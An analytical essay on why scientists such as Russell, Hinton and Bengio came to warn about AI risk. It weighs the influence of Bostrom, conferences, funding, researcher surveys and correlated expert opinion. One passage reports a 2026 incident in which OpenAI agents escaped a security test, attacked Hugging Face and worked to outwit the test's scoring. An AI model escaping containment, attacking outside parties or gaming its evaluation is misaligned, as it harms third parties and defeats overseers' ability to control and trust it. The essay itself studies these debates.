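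*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. One group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But the panel wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could judge how likely it was.

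Selman remembered the general mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen", but David McAllester, who chaired the group on the long term, told Khatchadourian that he would not claim to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years. Tegmark made a similar argument in 2013.

Publicity from enthusiasts outside the field had still helped to get AI researchers to discuss the danger, though it didn't persuade them. Some panelists thought the study was taking place amid a sense of urgency among non-experts, and the report gives as an example Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it. The panel also had a successor, a long-running project on the effects of AI that Bostrom's book did not influence. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the project back to the Asilomar study.

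### The meeting in Puerto Rico

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held its first big conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The institute barred journalists, forbade participants to report what anyone had said, and gave them long afternoon breaks on the beach to talk. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fist fights.

Russell gave one of the opening talks. The session on superintelligence, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk and a panel that included Yudkowsky and Vinge, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The institute's booklet *The Future of AI* (2015) has biographies of 77 participants. Hinton, Bengio and Hawking are not among them, nor are they named under the group photograph. Hinton's former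 student Sutskever did attend.

| | Asilomar panel, 2008–09 | Puerto Rico, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | AAAI, the researchers' own association | Tegmark's institute |
| Participants | 25 leading AI researchers | 77 people from AI, economics, law, philosophy and business |
| From the four institutes in the joint article | None | About 20 |
| From the five scientists | None | Russell and Tegmark |
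| Result | Scepticism, with a call for more research | An open letter calling for more research |

The contrast between the meetings is less striking given who attended. The Asilomar panellists were researchers chosen by their professional association, while about a quarter of the guests in Puerto Rico belonged to institutes that already considered the danger serious. The mood could therefore have changed even if no individual had changed his mind. Horvitz and Selman were also on the committee that organised the later conference.

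Five people took part in both: Selman, Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and David Parkes. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist, but says that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds. The main reason he gives is that machines were finally starting to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had written programs for reasoning and planning on the assumption that something else would supply the perception, and now they could connect the two. He also mentions the success of deep learning, which few had predicted, and how much companies were investing.

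Selman's slides don't mention Bostrom's book, although Bostrom spoke in the same session. This doesn't prove that the book had no effect, since a computer scientist might prefer to credit his own field rather than a philosopher. The advocates' influence does appear elsewhere in the slides, where Selman proposes "Friendly AI by design". The term is Yudkowsky's, but Selman puts Russell's name beside it, so by 2015 AI researchers could take up the advocates' ideas from someone in their own field.

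Bostrom's book and the advances in deep learning both came between the two meetings, so comparing the meetings can't separate the book's effect from that of deep learning. The period from 2012 to mid-2014 would be a better test, because deep learning had already produced impressive results but the book had not come out. Russell's 2013 panel and the joint article both date from that period. A survey of the Asilomar panelists at the start of 2014 would have shown how many others had already begun to worry.

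### What the open letter asked people to sign

The letter from Tegmark's institute was public by 11 January 2015, when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced more than 70 signatories. Musk and Hawking, both advisers to the Cambridge centre, had signed. AAAI's magazine later reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter. Six years earlier, the association's panel had instead suggested reassuring the public.

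But the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, was mild. It describes the potential benefits of AI as huge, cites the Asilomar panel as a precedent, and recommends more research to make AI robust and beneficial. It doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. Its strongest demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which hardly anyone in AI could oppose.

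Hinton and Bengio both signed the letter. So did LeCun, who still rejects the fear of extinction, and Etzioni, who had ridiculed it. At least eight of the 25 Asilomar panelists also signed. The letter attracted both sides, as its wording was presumably meant to do. Bengio was still arguing against the alarm in his own laboratory, so treating his signature as a sign of existential concern would date his change of mind eight years too early.

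The research agenda attached to the letter was bolder. It cited several papers from Yudkowsky's institute and contained the passage that Krueger quoted to Bengio. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) listed itself as one of its authors. The advocates had put their argument in a document attached to a letter that their critics were happy to sign. For Bengio, the agenda mattered more than the letter because it gave Krueger a respectable source to quote in an argument.

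### Did money manufacture the concern?

Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico meeting, according to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge. After the meeting, Musk pledged ten million dollars for AI safety research. Khatchadourian reports that academics applied for the money instead of mocking him, and that Bostrom's institute helped evaluate their proposals. Critics have seen such arrangements as evidence that a small network with rich patrons created the appearance of scientific alarm.

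Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues develop a serious version of this criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe a community that sustains itself through its own web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. Members of such a community may take each other's agreement as evidence, even though they all got their views from the same sources. The events of 2015 fit that description well. Tallinn had helped found two of the four institutes, staff from all four attended a conference he paid for, and some of them helped write the agenda and choose who got Musk's money.

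Wilks (2019), a computer scientist, argued in a lecture that science fiction had helped motivate Bostrom to revive an idea that goes back to Turing and Good. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that he dislikes science fiction. But even if Wilks is right, where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true, and Good recommended taking science fiction seriously now and then.

If money created the five scientists' beliefs, it should have come first. The table compares the dates.

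| Scientist | Evidence of concern | Known money for his work from the advocates' donors |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking | 2001, magazine interview | None |
| Tegmark | 2013, essay for Edge | 2014, from Tallinn and Wage, for his institute |
| Russell | 2009, textbook; November 2013, Dulwich talk | 2015 at the earliest, when Musk's grants began; 2016, from Open Philanthropy |
| Hinton | 2015, remark on control; early 2023, shorter timing belief | None |
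| Bengio | 2016, softer by Krueger's account; early 2023, alarm | July 2017, from Open Philanthropy |

None of the five is known to have received a grant before first showing concern. Only Bengio received money before becoming alarmed, and his alarm came almost six years later. Only Hinton says that an employer's money affected what he said in public, and that money, from Google, kept him quiet.

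Donors may still have influenced Russell indirectly. They had supported Yudkowsky and Bostrom for years before either appeared in his textbook, and without that support Yudkowsky might not have written the chapter that Russell and Norvig discussed. The dates in the table don't rule this out. But it would show only that donors paid someone to write down an argument, as universities and foundations do for most arguments. Russell still had to find it convincing, and he had no known financial reason to do so in 2009. Sceptics had money too. In 2015 LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and companies were spending far more on building AI than Musk had pledged for making it safe.

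The criticism is stronger as a claim about who gets heard. Donors can't easily buy a professor's belief, but they can give him a conference to speak at, students and colleagues who share his interest, and the standing that comes from both. Puerto Rico brought together people who, Tegmark said, "are not usually in the same room". A young researcher who had feared for his career could now point to a letter signed by the president of AAAI, and apply for a grant. Researchers who thought the subject was a mistake got no comparable help to organise and say so. As a result, by the later 2010s the number of people working on AI safety was a poor measure of how many experts had examined the argument and accepted it.

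### What the book and the meetings moved

*Superintelligence* probably influenced how Hawking argued his case more than it influenced how the other four argued theirs. He began using the argument about goals, which he probably got from Tegmark, only after the book had made it widely known.

*Superintelligence* was published too late to have changed what Russell believed, but the conversations behind it may have happened early enough to influence him. Emails in which Bostrom sent him drafts would show how early he saw the full argument. Hinton talked to Bostrom at the Royal Society in 2015 and went on with his research, so neither the book nor Bostrom persuaded him that the danger was urgent.

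The book may even have delayed Bengio's fear of AI. Khatchadourian thought it had helped to polarise the debate, making it hard for researchers to take a middle position, and Bengio played down the danger on the radio during the publicity about the book. Krueger and Russell did more to soften his view that the danger was small. He heard Russell at the 2017 successor to the Puerto Rico conference, which is the clearest case of the meetings themselves influencing one of the five. It left him more interested in the control problem, but it didn't make him expect advanced AI any sooner.

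## Whether progress in AI explains the conversions

Selman told the Puerto Rico meeting that AI researchers had changed their minds mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Perhaps the five scientists also changed their minds because they saw AI improve. If so, their warnings should have come soon after striking results, and others who understood those results should have reacted similarly.

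The table lists five results that could have changed an informed observer's mind. For each result, it names any of the five men who gave an early warning in the following six months.

| Date | Result | Warnings within six months |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | A network built by Hinton and two students won the ImageNet contest for labelling photographs, with 15.3% errors against 26.2% for the runner-up | Tegmark's essay for Edge |
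| December 2013 | A program by DeepMind learned seven Atari video games from the screen and the score, and beat an expert player at three | The joint article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one | None |
| May 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable connections, did new tasks after seeing a few examples | None |
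| November 2022 to March 2023 | ChatGPT held conversations with the public; GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a mock bar exam, by OpenAI's account | Bengio and Hinton |

The timing of Hinton's and Bengio's conversions fits this explanation best, but such a fit could easily arise by chance. The six-month periods after these results cover 30 of the 127 months between October 2012 and May 2023, so a date picked at random would fall in one of them about one time in four. A longer list of results would make a chance match even more likely. The better evidence is that Bengio described in print in 2016 what machines could not yet do, and ChatGPT later did more or less that.

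Any explanation must also account for the advances that alarmed neither Hinton nor Bengio. Hinton helped to build the program that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but in 2015 he still expected no human-level AI before 2070. GPT-3 worked on the same principle as ChatGPT and came out two and a half years earlier, in 2020, but neither man raised the alarm then. Perhaps they had to talk to such a machine before they could take it seriously. ChatGPT also gave them an audience, because reporters who had ignored GPT-3 now wanted to know whether AI was dangerous.

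Progress in AI explains less about Russell's conversion. He and Norvig published their pages on the end of the human race almost three years before the ImageNet result, and he gave his Dulwich talk a month before DeepMind's Atari paper. Only the ImageNet result came early enough that it could have led him to give the problem higher priority, and he later described deep learning's successes as demonstrations of old ideas.

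Tegmark's essay came a few months after ImageNet, but its argument required only a 1% chance of superintelligence within a lifetime, which he could have believed without any new result. Hawking first warned about AI in 2001, eleven years before ImageNet, and based his warning on the growing speed of computers. When he, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek listed recent landmarks in their joint article, they chose self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri, none of which are in the table.

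### LeCun, who saw the same results

LeCun is the obvious person to compare with Hinton and Bengio. He shared their Turing Award, had worked on the same methods for as long, and watched the same chatbots appear. He knew the early advocates' argument well enough to argue against it in public. But he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

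He thinks today's systems are a long way from what the others fear. At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that outside mathematics and software, AI merely reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). It doesn't understand the physical world, and he thinks that will take a new kind of system that can predict what happens next as people do. He added that AI improves gradually, in one field after another, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and take over. He thinks that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft.

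LeCun has also doubted that a machine would want control. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* describes his outlook as an engineer's optimism and contrasts it with the caution of Amodei, who favours strict regulation.

LeCun's point about gradual progress is a serious answer to Bostrom but a weaker one to Russell, whose argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. His exception for mathematics and software is large, because AI is software, and a machine that writes software well can help build its successor.

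The sharpest disagreement is over an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a security test and attacked the company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had put them in leaky, badly designed enclosures. But nobody had asked them to attack a company. Outside investigators found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to work out how the test was scored and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. Russell could cite this as an example of a machine pursuing the objective it was given in a way its makers didn't want. LeCun thinks OpenAI should have built a better enclosure. Both may be right, but the two men disagree about whether engineers can keep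 building better enclosures once the machines are cleverer than they are.

LeCun has a stake in the answer because he founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models, but he rejected the fear of extinction long before founding the company. Bengio has a similar stake in his own safety project. We can't tell whether either man's arguments are good from his interests alone.

So neither seeing the results nor hearing the argument was enough to alarm an expert. Before they raised the alarm, Bengio had heard the argument for about ten years, and Hinton had discussed the subject with Bostrom in 2015.

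### The cases side by side

LeCun saw the same results, but he didn't think they brought human-level AI close. The next table therefore sorts people by how they judged progress at the time and whether they are known to have come across the early advocates' argument.

| | Did not think existing methods were close to human-level AI | Thought they might be |
|---|---|---|
| **Known contact with the argument** | Hinton in 2015, Bengio in 2019 and LeCun in 2026 did not raise the alarm; Tegmark and Russell in 2013 did | Hinton and Bengio in 2023 raised the alarm |
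| **No known contact** | Hawking in 2001 gave one warning | None of the six |

The top right-hand cell suggests that the argument is persuasive when combined with a sense of rapid progress. But in the top left-hand cell, Russell, Tegmark and, in 2019, Bengio all knew the argument and expected a long wait, and only Russell and Tegmark warned about AI. Unlike Bengio at that time, they thought that a distant or improbable catastrophe was worth worrying about now.

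Even someone in the top right-hand cell, who believes that superhuman machines are near and understands that people may lose control of them, may welcome that loss of control. Bengio said that Sutton had argued along these lines.

One counterexample in a table like this is enough to show that something is not sufficient, but the table can't show how often people who knew the argument and were impressed by ChatGPT became alarmed. Five of the six men are in it because they gave warnings, and LeCun is there because he is the most famous person who didn't. Someone who picked six other eminent researchers could fill the top right-hand cell with people who went on working as before. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher describes some colleagues like this, who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough but "otherwise seem to live their lives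 as before".

The columns may also be partly a result of the alarm they are supposed to explain. Someone who has decided that AI is dangerous may describe its progress as faster than they did before, and someone who wants to stay calm may look for what the machines still can't do, as Bengio says he did when ChatGPT came out.

### What thousands of researchers thought

Surveys cover far more people, who weren't chosen for their opinions. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times. It asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates are the years by which the combined forecasts give a 50% chance that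 machines will reach that level.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | Machines better at every task | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

AI Impacts published the last survey only in September 2026, and the figures here come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2016 extinction figure comes from a slightly different question about "extremely bad" outcomes.

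The respondents' forecasts changed much as Hinton's and Bengio's did. The forecast date moved by one year over the six years that included GPT-3, then by thirteen in the single year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. So ChatGPT seems to have affected the whole field, and Hinton's and Bengio's shorter estimates need no special explanation. But the open letters and Hinton's resignation may also have influenced the respondents, who had had months to read about them by the autumn of 2023.

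Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of particular abilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, with those from the year before. On average the dates came forward by only one year, and for 11 tasks they moved back. Many of the tasks already had dates within a decade, so they had less room to move. Still, it is odd that the date for doing everything came forward by thirteen years when the dates for particular tasks hardly changed.

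Researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction was already 5% in 2016, years before chatbots became impressive, and it stayed at 5% through the year when the dates moved most. Researchers may have judged the two questions separately. The main question about extinction had no deadline, so someone could expect superhuman machines sooner without thinking them any more dangerous. The median then doubled to 10% by December 2024, when the dates moved by only five years. The warnings of 2023 may have had a delayed effect, newer models may have seemed more dangerous, or a somewhat different group may have answered.

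### How far to trust the surveys

The wording of a survey question can change forecasts about AI more than six years of research does. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than people, and the combined answer was 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely this was by certain years, and those answers put the 50% chance 34 years away. When they asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116 instead of 2047, though the two questions sound almost the same.

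An earlier poll supports the same point. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median date of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence. They had published a short version in 2014, before AlphaGo or GPT-3, yet their date is earlier than the one AI Impacts got in 2016. The dates differ because Müller and Bostrom asked different people and set a lower bar, not because the field had gone backwards. They asked about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

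Changes between surveys are therefore more reliable than the dates themselves, provided that the question stays the same. The expected wait shortened in 2023 even on the least favourable comparison, since the wording that produced the longest wait that year gave 34 years, against 37 for the 2022 survey as a whole. AI Impacts also invited researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, but Grace and her colleagues found that this made no notable difference to the answers.

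Non-response is a bigger worry for the extinction estimates. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results online in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI may not have opened the survey. In the last survey, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. That is about 760 people, fewer than 4% of the 19,874 whom AI Impacts had invited. In the worst case, if everyone else invited thought the danger negligible, the median would be close to zero.

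Self-selection is very unlikely to explain the survey's results, for reasons set out in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so the question about extinction gave people little reason to stay away. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had discussed the social effects of superhuman machines a few times at most gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the self-selected audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before anyone had spoken.

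According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), such surveys may also be biased in the other direction, toward earlier dates, because they may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

The median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Many agree with LeCun, and many others with Hinton. In 2023 the middle 90% of answers to one extinction question ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

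Researchers who see a worrying chance of catastrophe do not necessarily campaign about it, either. Portfolio reports that in the last survey, 34% of researchers thought faster AI progress would be best for the next five years, and 34% preferred slower progress. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could name any concern. Many researchers apparently accept a 10% chance of catastrophe and give priority to something else, as Hinton did in 2015.

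### An argument with an "if" in it

The control claim applies only if people build machines more capable than themselves. Perhaps the early advocates and others supplied the claim, and progress in AI convinced people that such machines would be built.

This joint explanation fits Bengio very well, since he had accepted the conditional by 2019 and changed his estimate of the date in the winter of 2022–23. It fits Hinton too, although he may have worked out his version of the conditional himself. It would also explain why the same chatbots did not alarm LeCun, who accepts neither the conditional nor the claim that language models are close to human-level AI.

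Progress in AI may have made the subject respectable as well as urgent. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* says that academic AI researchers avoided speculating about the future because their field had earned a bad reputation by promising too much, but that "not much speculation is needed" now that machines can do so much. A cautious professor who half believed the control claim in 2015 would also have had to defend a forecast of AI progress, while by 2023 he could point to ChatGPT.

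One kind of evidence against the joint explanation would be a person who became alarmed without ever meeting the argument. Turing in 1951 and Hawking in 2001 both became alarmed before the advocates could have reached them, so people don't need Bostrom or Yudkowsky to supply the conditional, which is short enough to think of alone. Stronger evidence would be a deep-learning researcher who had never thought about control, tried ChatGPT and became a campaigner within weeks. The best place to look for one is among the hundreds of people who signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, though by then few can have avoided the argument altogether.

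Evidence is mixed on whether exposure to the argument makes researchers in general more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. That could be because learning about the argument worries people, or because worried people read about it. AI Impacts found no such difference in the median, but it asked how much thought people had given the subject, and a person can think about it a good deal without reading the advocates.

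The other kind of evidence would be a mass conversion before any striking result, and there was none. If hundreds of researchers had become alarmed in 2005, say, after reading Yudkowsky, that would have shown that the argument was enough by itself. Instead, the panel of leading researchers that met at Asilomar in 2009 was sceptical, and the wider field's forecasts barely changed between 2016 and 2022, although *Superintelligence* was already well known.

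### The test of 2025 and 2026

AI has advanced a great deal since Hinton and Bengio spoke out, which provides a second test of the rival explanations. If progress alone were enough to convert people, LeCun and other informed sceptics should have changed their minds by now. If the joint explanation is right, those who change their minds should mostly be people who already accepted the control claim.

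Many of those people did become more alarmed or more outspoken in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on giving AI systems human values, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% (L.A. Times, 2026, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*). Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

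LeCun did not change his mind, and neither did Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that AI was already doing harm, but called talk of extinction by 2030 absurd and said such talk had made matters worse.

The joint explanation predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak support for it. The people who became more alarmed were already worried, and some had made AI safety their career. Unlike ImageNet or GPT-4, the attack was evidence about control as well as capability. People who changed their minds after it may have been responding to the agents' behaviour rather than to how soon superhuman machines might arrive.

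Bengio's case is a better test of whether progress in AI explains the fear. He thinks powerful AI may be only a few years away, yet his work on Scientist AI has made him less afraid that humans will lose control of it. If progress alone drove his fear, he would have become more afraid.

It is too early to say how the wider field has interpreted these two years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 52% still thought human-level AI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Some thought the risk of an AI catastrophe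 was low, some thought nobody could estimate it, and three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%. Both samples are too small to reveal a trend.

AI Impacts could learn more by surveying the people who answered in December 2024 again. Those who thought then that advanced AI would be dangerous but distant were in the position Bengio was in before ChatGPT. If they now expect advanced AI sooner but give the danger no more attention, that would count strongly against the joint explanation.

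## Estimating what would have happened without the early advocates

If the early advocates supplied an argument and progress in AI made it urgent, both deserve some credit for changing these men's minds. One way to estimate the advocates' share is to ask how much later each man would have spoken out without them. The answer depends on whether we imagine history without Bostrom's 2014 book, without Bostrom himself, or without any of the early advocates. People who disagree about Bostrom's influence may be imagining different cases.

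### What to take away

If Oxford University Press had turned down *Superintelligence*, most of Bostrom's influence on the five would have survived, because two conferences held before its publication would still have taken place. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and that its chapter on AI got out of hand. Guests at a conference in Oxford in January 2011 received an early manuscript, three and a half years before publication. Bostrom's institute also hosted a conference in September 2013, where Russell gave the keynote address two months before he tried out his ideas in Dulwich.

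Without Bostrom, the world would have had neither, nor his institute, nor the 2002 article that he and Tegmark cited in their doomsday paper. Yudkowsky would also have had fewer readers, because Bostrom co-edited the volume containing the Yudkowsky chapter that Russell and Norvig discussed, and LessWrong grew out of a group blog that Bostrom's institute started in 2006. But Yudkowsky had his own institute and Omohundro had his own paper, and Tallinn could still have come across Yudkowsky's essays and funded efforts to get others to take them seriously.

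Without the early advocates, a scientist could still have read Turing, Wiener, Good or Minsky, or Bill Joy's article in *Wired*, and would have seen Kubrick's film and heard Kurzweil's forecasts. Russell would still have asked in his textbook what happens if AI succeeds, and the machines would still have improved. Somebody else might also have written Bostrom's book, since many people had already had the idea. The estimates below assume that nobody would have written it, which makes the advocates look more important than if someone had.

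The estimates also assume that AI would have advanced at the same speed, which is doubtful. Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2011 conference soon after co-founding DeepMind, and Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI, according to Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. If the advocates helped inspire the companies, ChatGPT might have come later without their influence, and Hinton and Bengio might have become alarmed later too.

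### Influence as years of advance

Suppose that a scientist whom the advocates never reached has the same chance, h, of speaking out in each year. The chance that he has spoken within t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t

If h is 30%, he has a 70% chance of staying silent for one year and a 49% chance of staying silent for two, so the chance that he has spoken within two years is 51%. If h is 10%, the chance that he has spoken is 47% after six years and 52% after seven. The time it takes for this chance to pass 50% is a reasonable measure of how much earlier the advocates led him to speak. That would be about two years if h is 30% and seven if h is 10%.

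The yearly chance would have risen after ChatGPT, because it made the danger seem nearer and the subject more respectable, and reporters went looking for experts. In the second part of his memoir for The Real AI, Krueger writes that the next big change in his field was technological rather than cultural. Language models showed the whole AI community that the problems he and others had worried about for over a decade were real. But some of the rise depended on the advocates, who had given reporters a vocabulary and a list of people to call.

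The next table applies the method to a world without any of the early advocates. Every yearly chance in it is a judgment. The yearly chances start in April 2014 for Russell, Tegmark and Hawking, in March 2023 for Bengio and in May 2023 for Hinton.

| Scientist | Yearly chance of speaking out anyway (high and low) | Advance | Reason for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | 30% and 10% | 2 to 7 years | He had raised the question himself by 1995, but in 2003 he still thought ordinary good design would probably answer it. |
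| Tegmark | 20% and 5%, the latter rising to 30% after ChatGPT | 3 to 9 years | He was used to taking small chances of disaster seriously, but Tallinn's money helped him to found an institute. |
| Hawking | 50% and 10% | 1 year, or no further warning before he died | Reporters would have kept asking him about the future, but he gave only one known warning in the thirteen years before the joint article. |
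| Hinton | 80% and 40% | 5 to 16 months | His own research had shortened his estimate, and he was about to retire. |
| Bengio | 50% and 20% | 1 to 3 years | Chatbots had more or less passed a test he described in 2016, but Krueger and Russell had taught him why that mattered. |

Tegmark's row shows how ChatGPT limits the credit due to the early advocates. At 5% a year, he would have had a 36% chance of speaking out by the time ChatGPT appeared, and the higher rate after that would have raised his chance above one half in about eight months. If the rate had stayed at 5%, that would have taken until late 2027. At 10% a year, Hawking would have had only about a one in three chance of warning about AI again before he died in March 2018. This estimate does not apply to his 2001 warning.

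The delays also depend on each other. If Russell had waited until 2020, Bengio would not have heard his talk in 2017 or read his book in 2019. This is one reason Bengio's lower figure is only 20%.

All these figures assume that the advocates caused each man to speak out when he did. If they didn't, the advance is zero, which is the most likely answer for Hinton. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance that the advocates led him to speak out a year earlier should credit them with an expected advance of three months.

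The advance is smaller if we remove only Bostrom. If the other advocates would still have doubled Russell's and Tegmark's yearly chances of speaking out, the advance falls to between nine months and three years for Russell and between one and seven years for Tegmark. If only Bostrom's book had not been published, the advance is zero for Russell, Tegmark and Hawking, who had already spoken out. There is no sign that the book hastened Hinton's or Bengio's warning.

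### How many witnesses the five amount to

Even if Hinton would have given his warning only a few months later without the early advocates, it could still add little evidence to Bengio's. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this smaller number tends to be "remarkably low".

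A common formula gives that smaller number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of witnesses and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the witnesses always make the same ones. The errors of n independent witnesses partly cancel when their judgments are averaged, so the variance of the average is one nth of a single witness's variance. Correlated errors cancel less, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the number of independent witnesses whose average would have the same variance.

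The table applies the formula to five experts. The last column is based on the earlier assumption that each independent expert's warning doubles the odds that the danger is real.

| Average correlation | Five witnesses count as | They multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Additional witnesses soon add little evidence if their opinions are correlated. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the limit for a large group as the equivalent of 1/r independent witnesses, where r is the correlation between their opinions. At a correlation of 0.2, the hundreds of people who signed the statement on extinction would count as at most five.

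Skill doesn't make judges' errors independent either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI systems that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of ten judges built from five fairly weak models had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4. People aren't language models, but Hinton and Bengio have spent their careers on the same methods and could make the same mistakes.

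The formula assumes that the witnesses are all equally reliable, which is hard to believe of Russell and Hawking on AI. It also needs a value for r. Hossain and his colleagues could measure r because their ten judges had all answered 1,133 questions with known answers. The five scientists have each given a verdict on only one question, and nobody knows the answer, so any value of r for them is again a judgment.

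A simple model of copying helps to choose a sensible correlation. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) considers voters who sometimes follow an opinion leader and otherwise decide for themselves. If each follows the leader with probability p, and all are equally competent, the correlation between any two voters is p². A correlation of 0.2 means that each voter copies 45% of the time, 0.5 means 71%, and 0.8 means 89%. The last figure is too high for these five, because Bengio disputed the advocates' argument before he accepted it, Hawking had his own version of it in 2001, and Hinton's case about timing came from his own research.

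Of the ten pairs among the five men, four have strong links: Tegmark and Hawking, Tegmark and Russell, Russell and Bengio, and Bengio and Hinton. If the correlation is 0.5 in those pairs and 0.1 in the other six, the average is 0.26 and the five count as about 2.5 independent witnesses. That number rises to 2.9 if the correlation in the linked pairs is 0.3, and falls to 2 if it is 0.8. Two to three is therefore a fair range for the general claim that advanced AI could escape human control. There are fewer witnesses on timing, because only Hinton and Bengio based their warnings on a new and much shorter estimate. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.3 independent witnesses.

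### Shared evidence and copying

In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four senses in which opinions can be independent. Which one applies depends on how people interact and what evidence they share. In the 2013 version, they point out that opinions formed in complete isolation can still be statistically dependent. A common cause such as ChatGPT can create this dependence.

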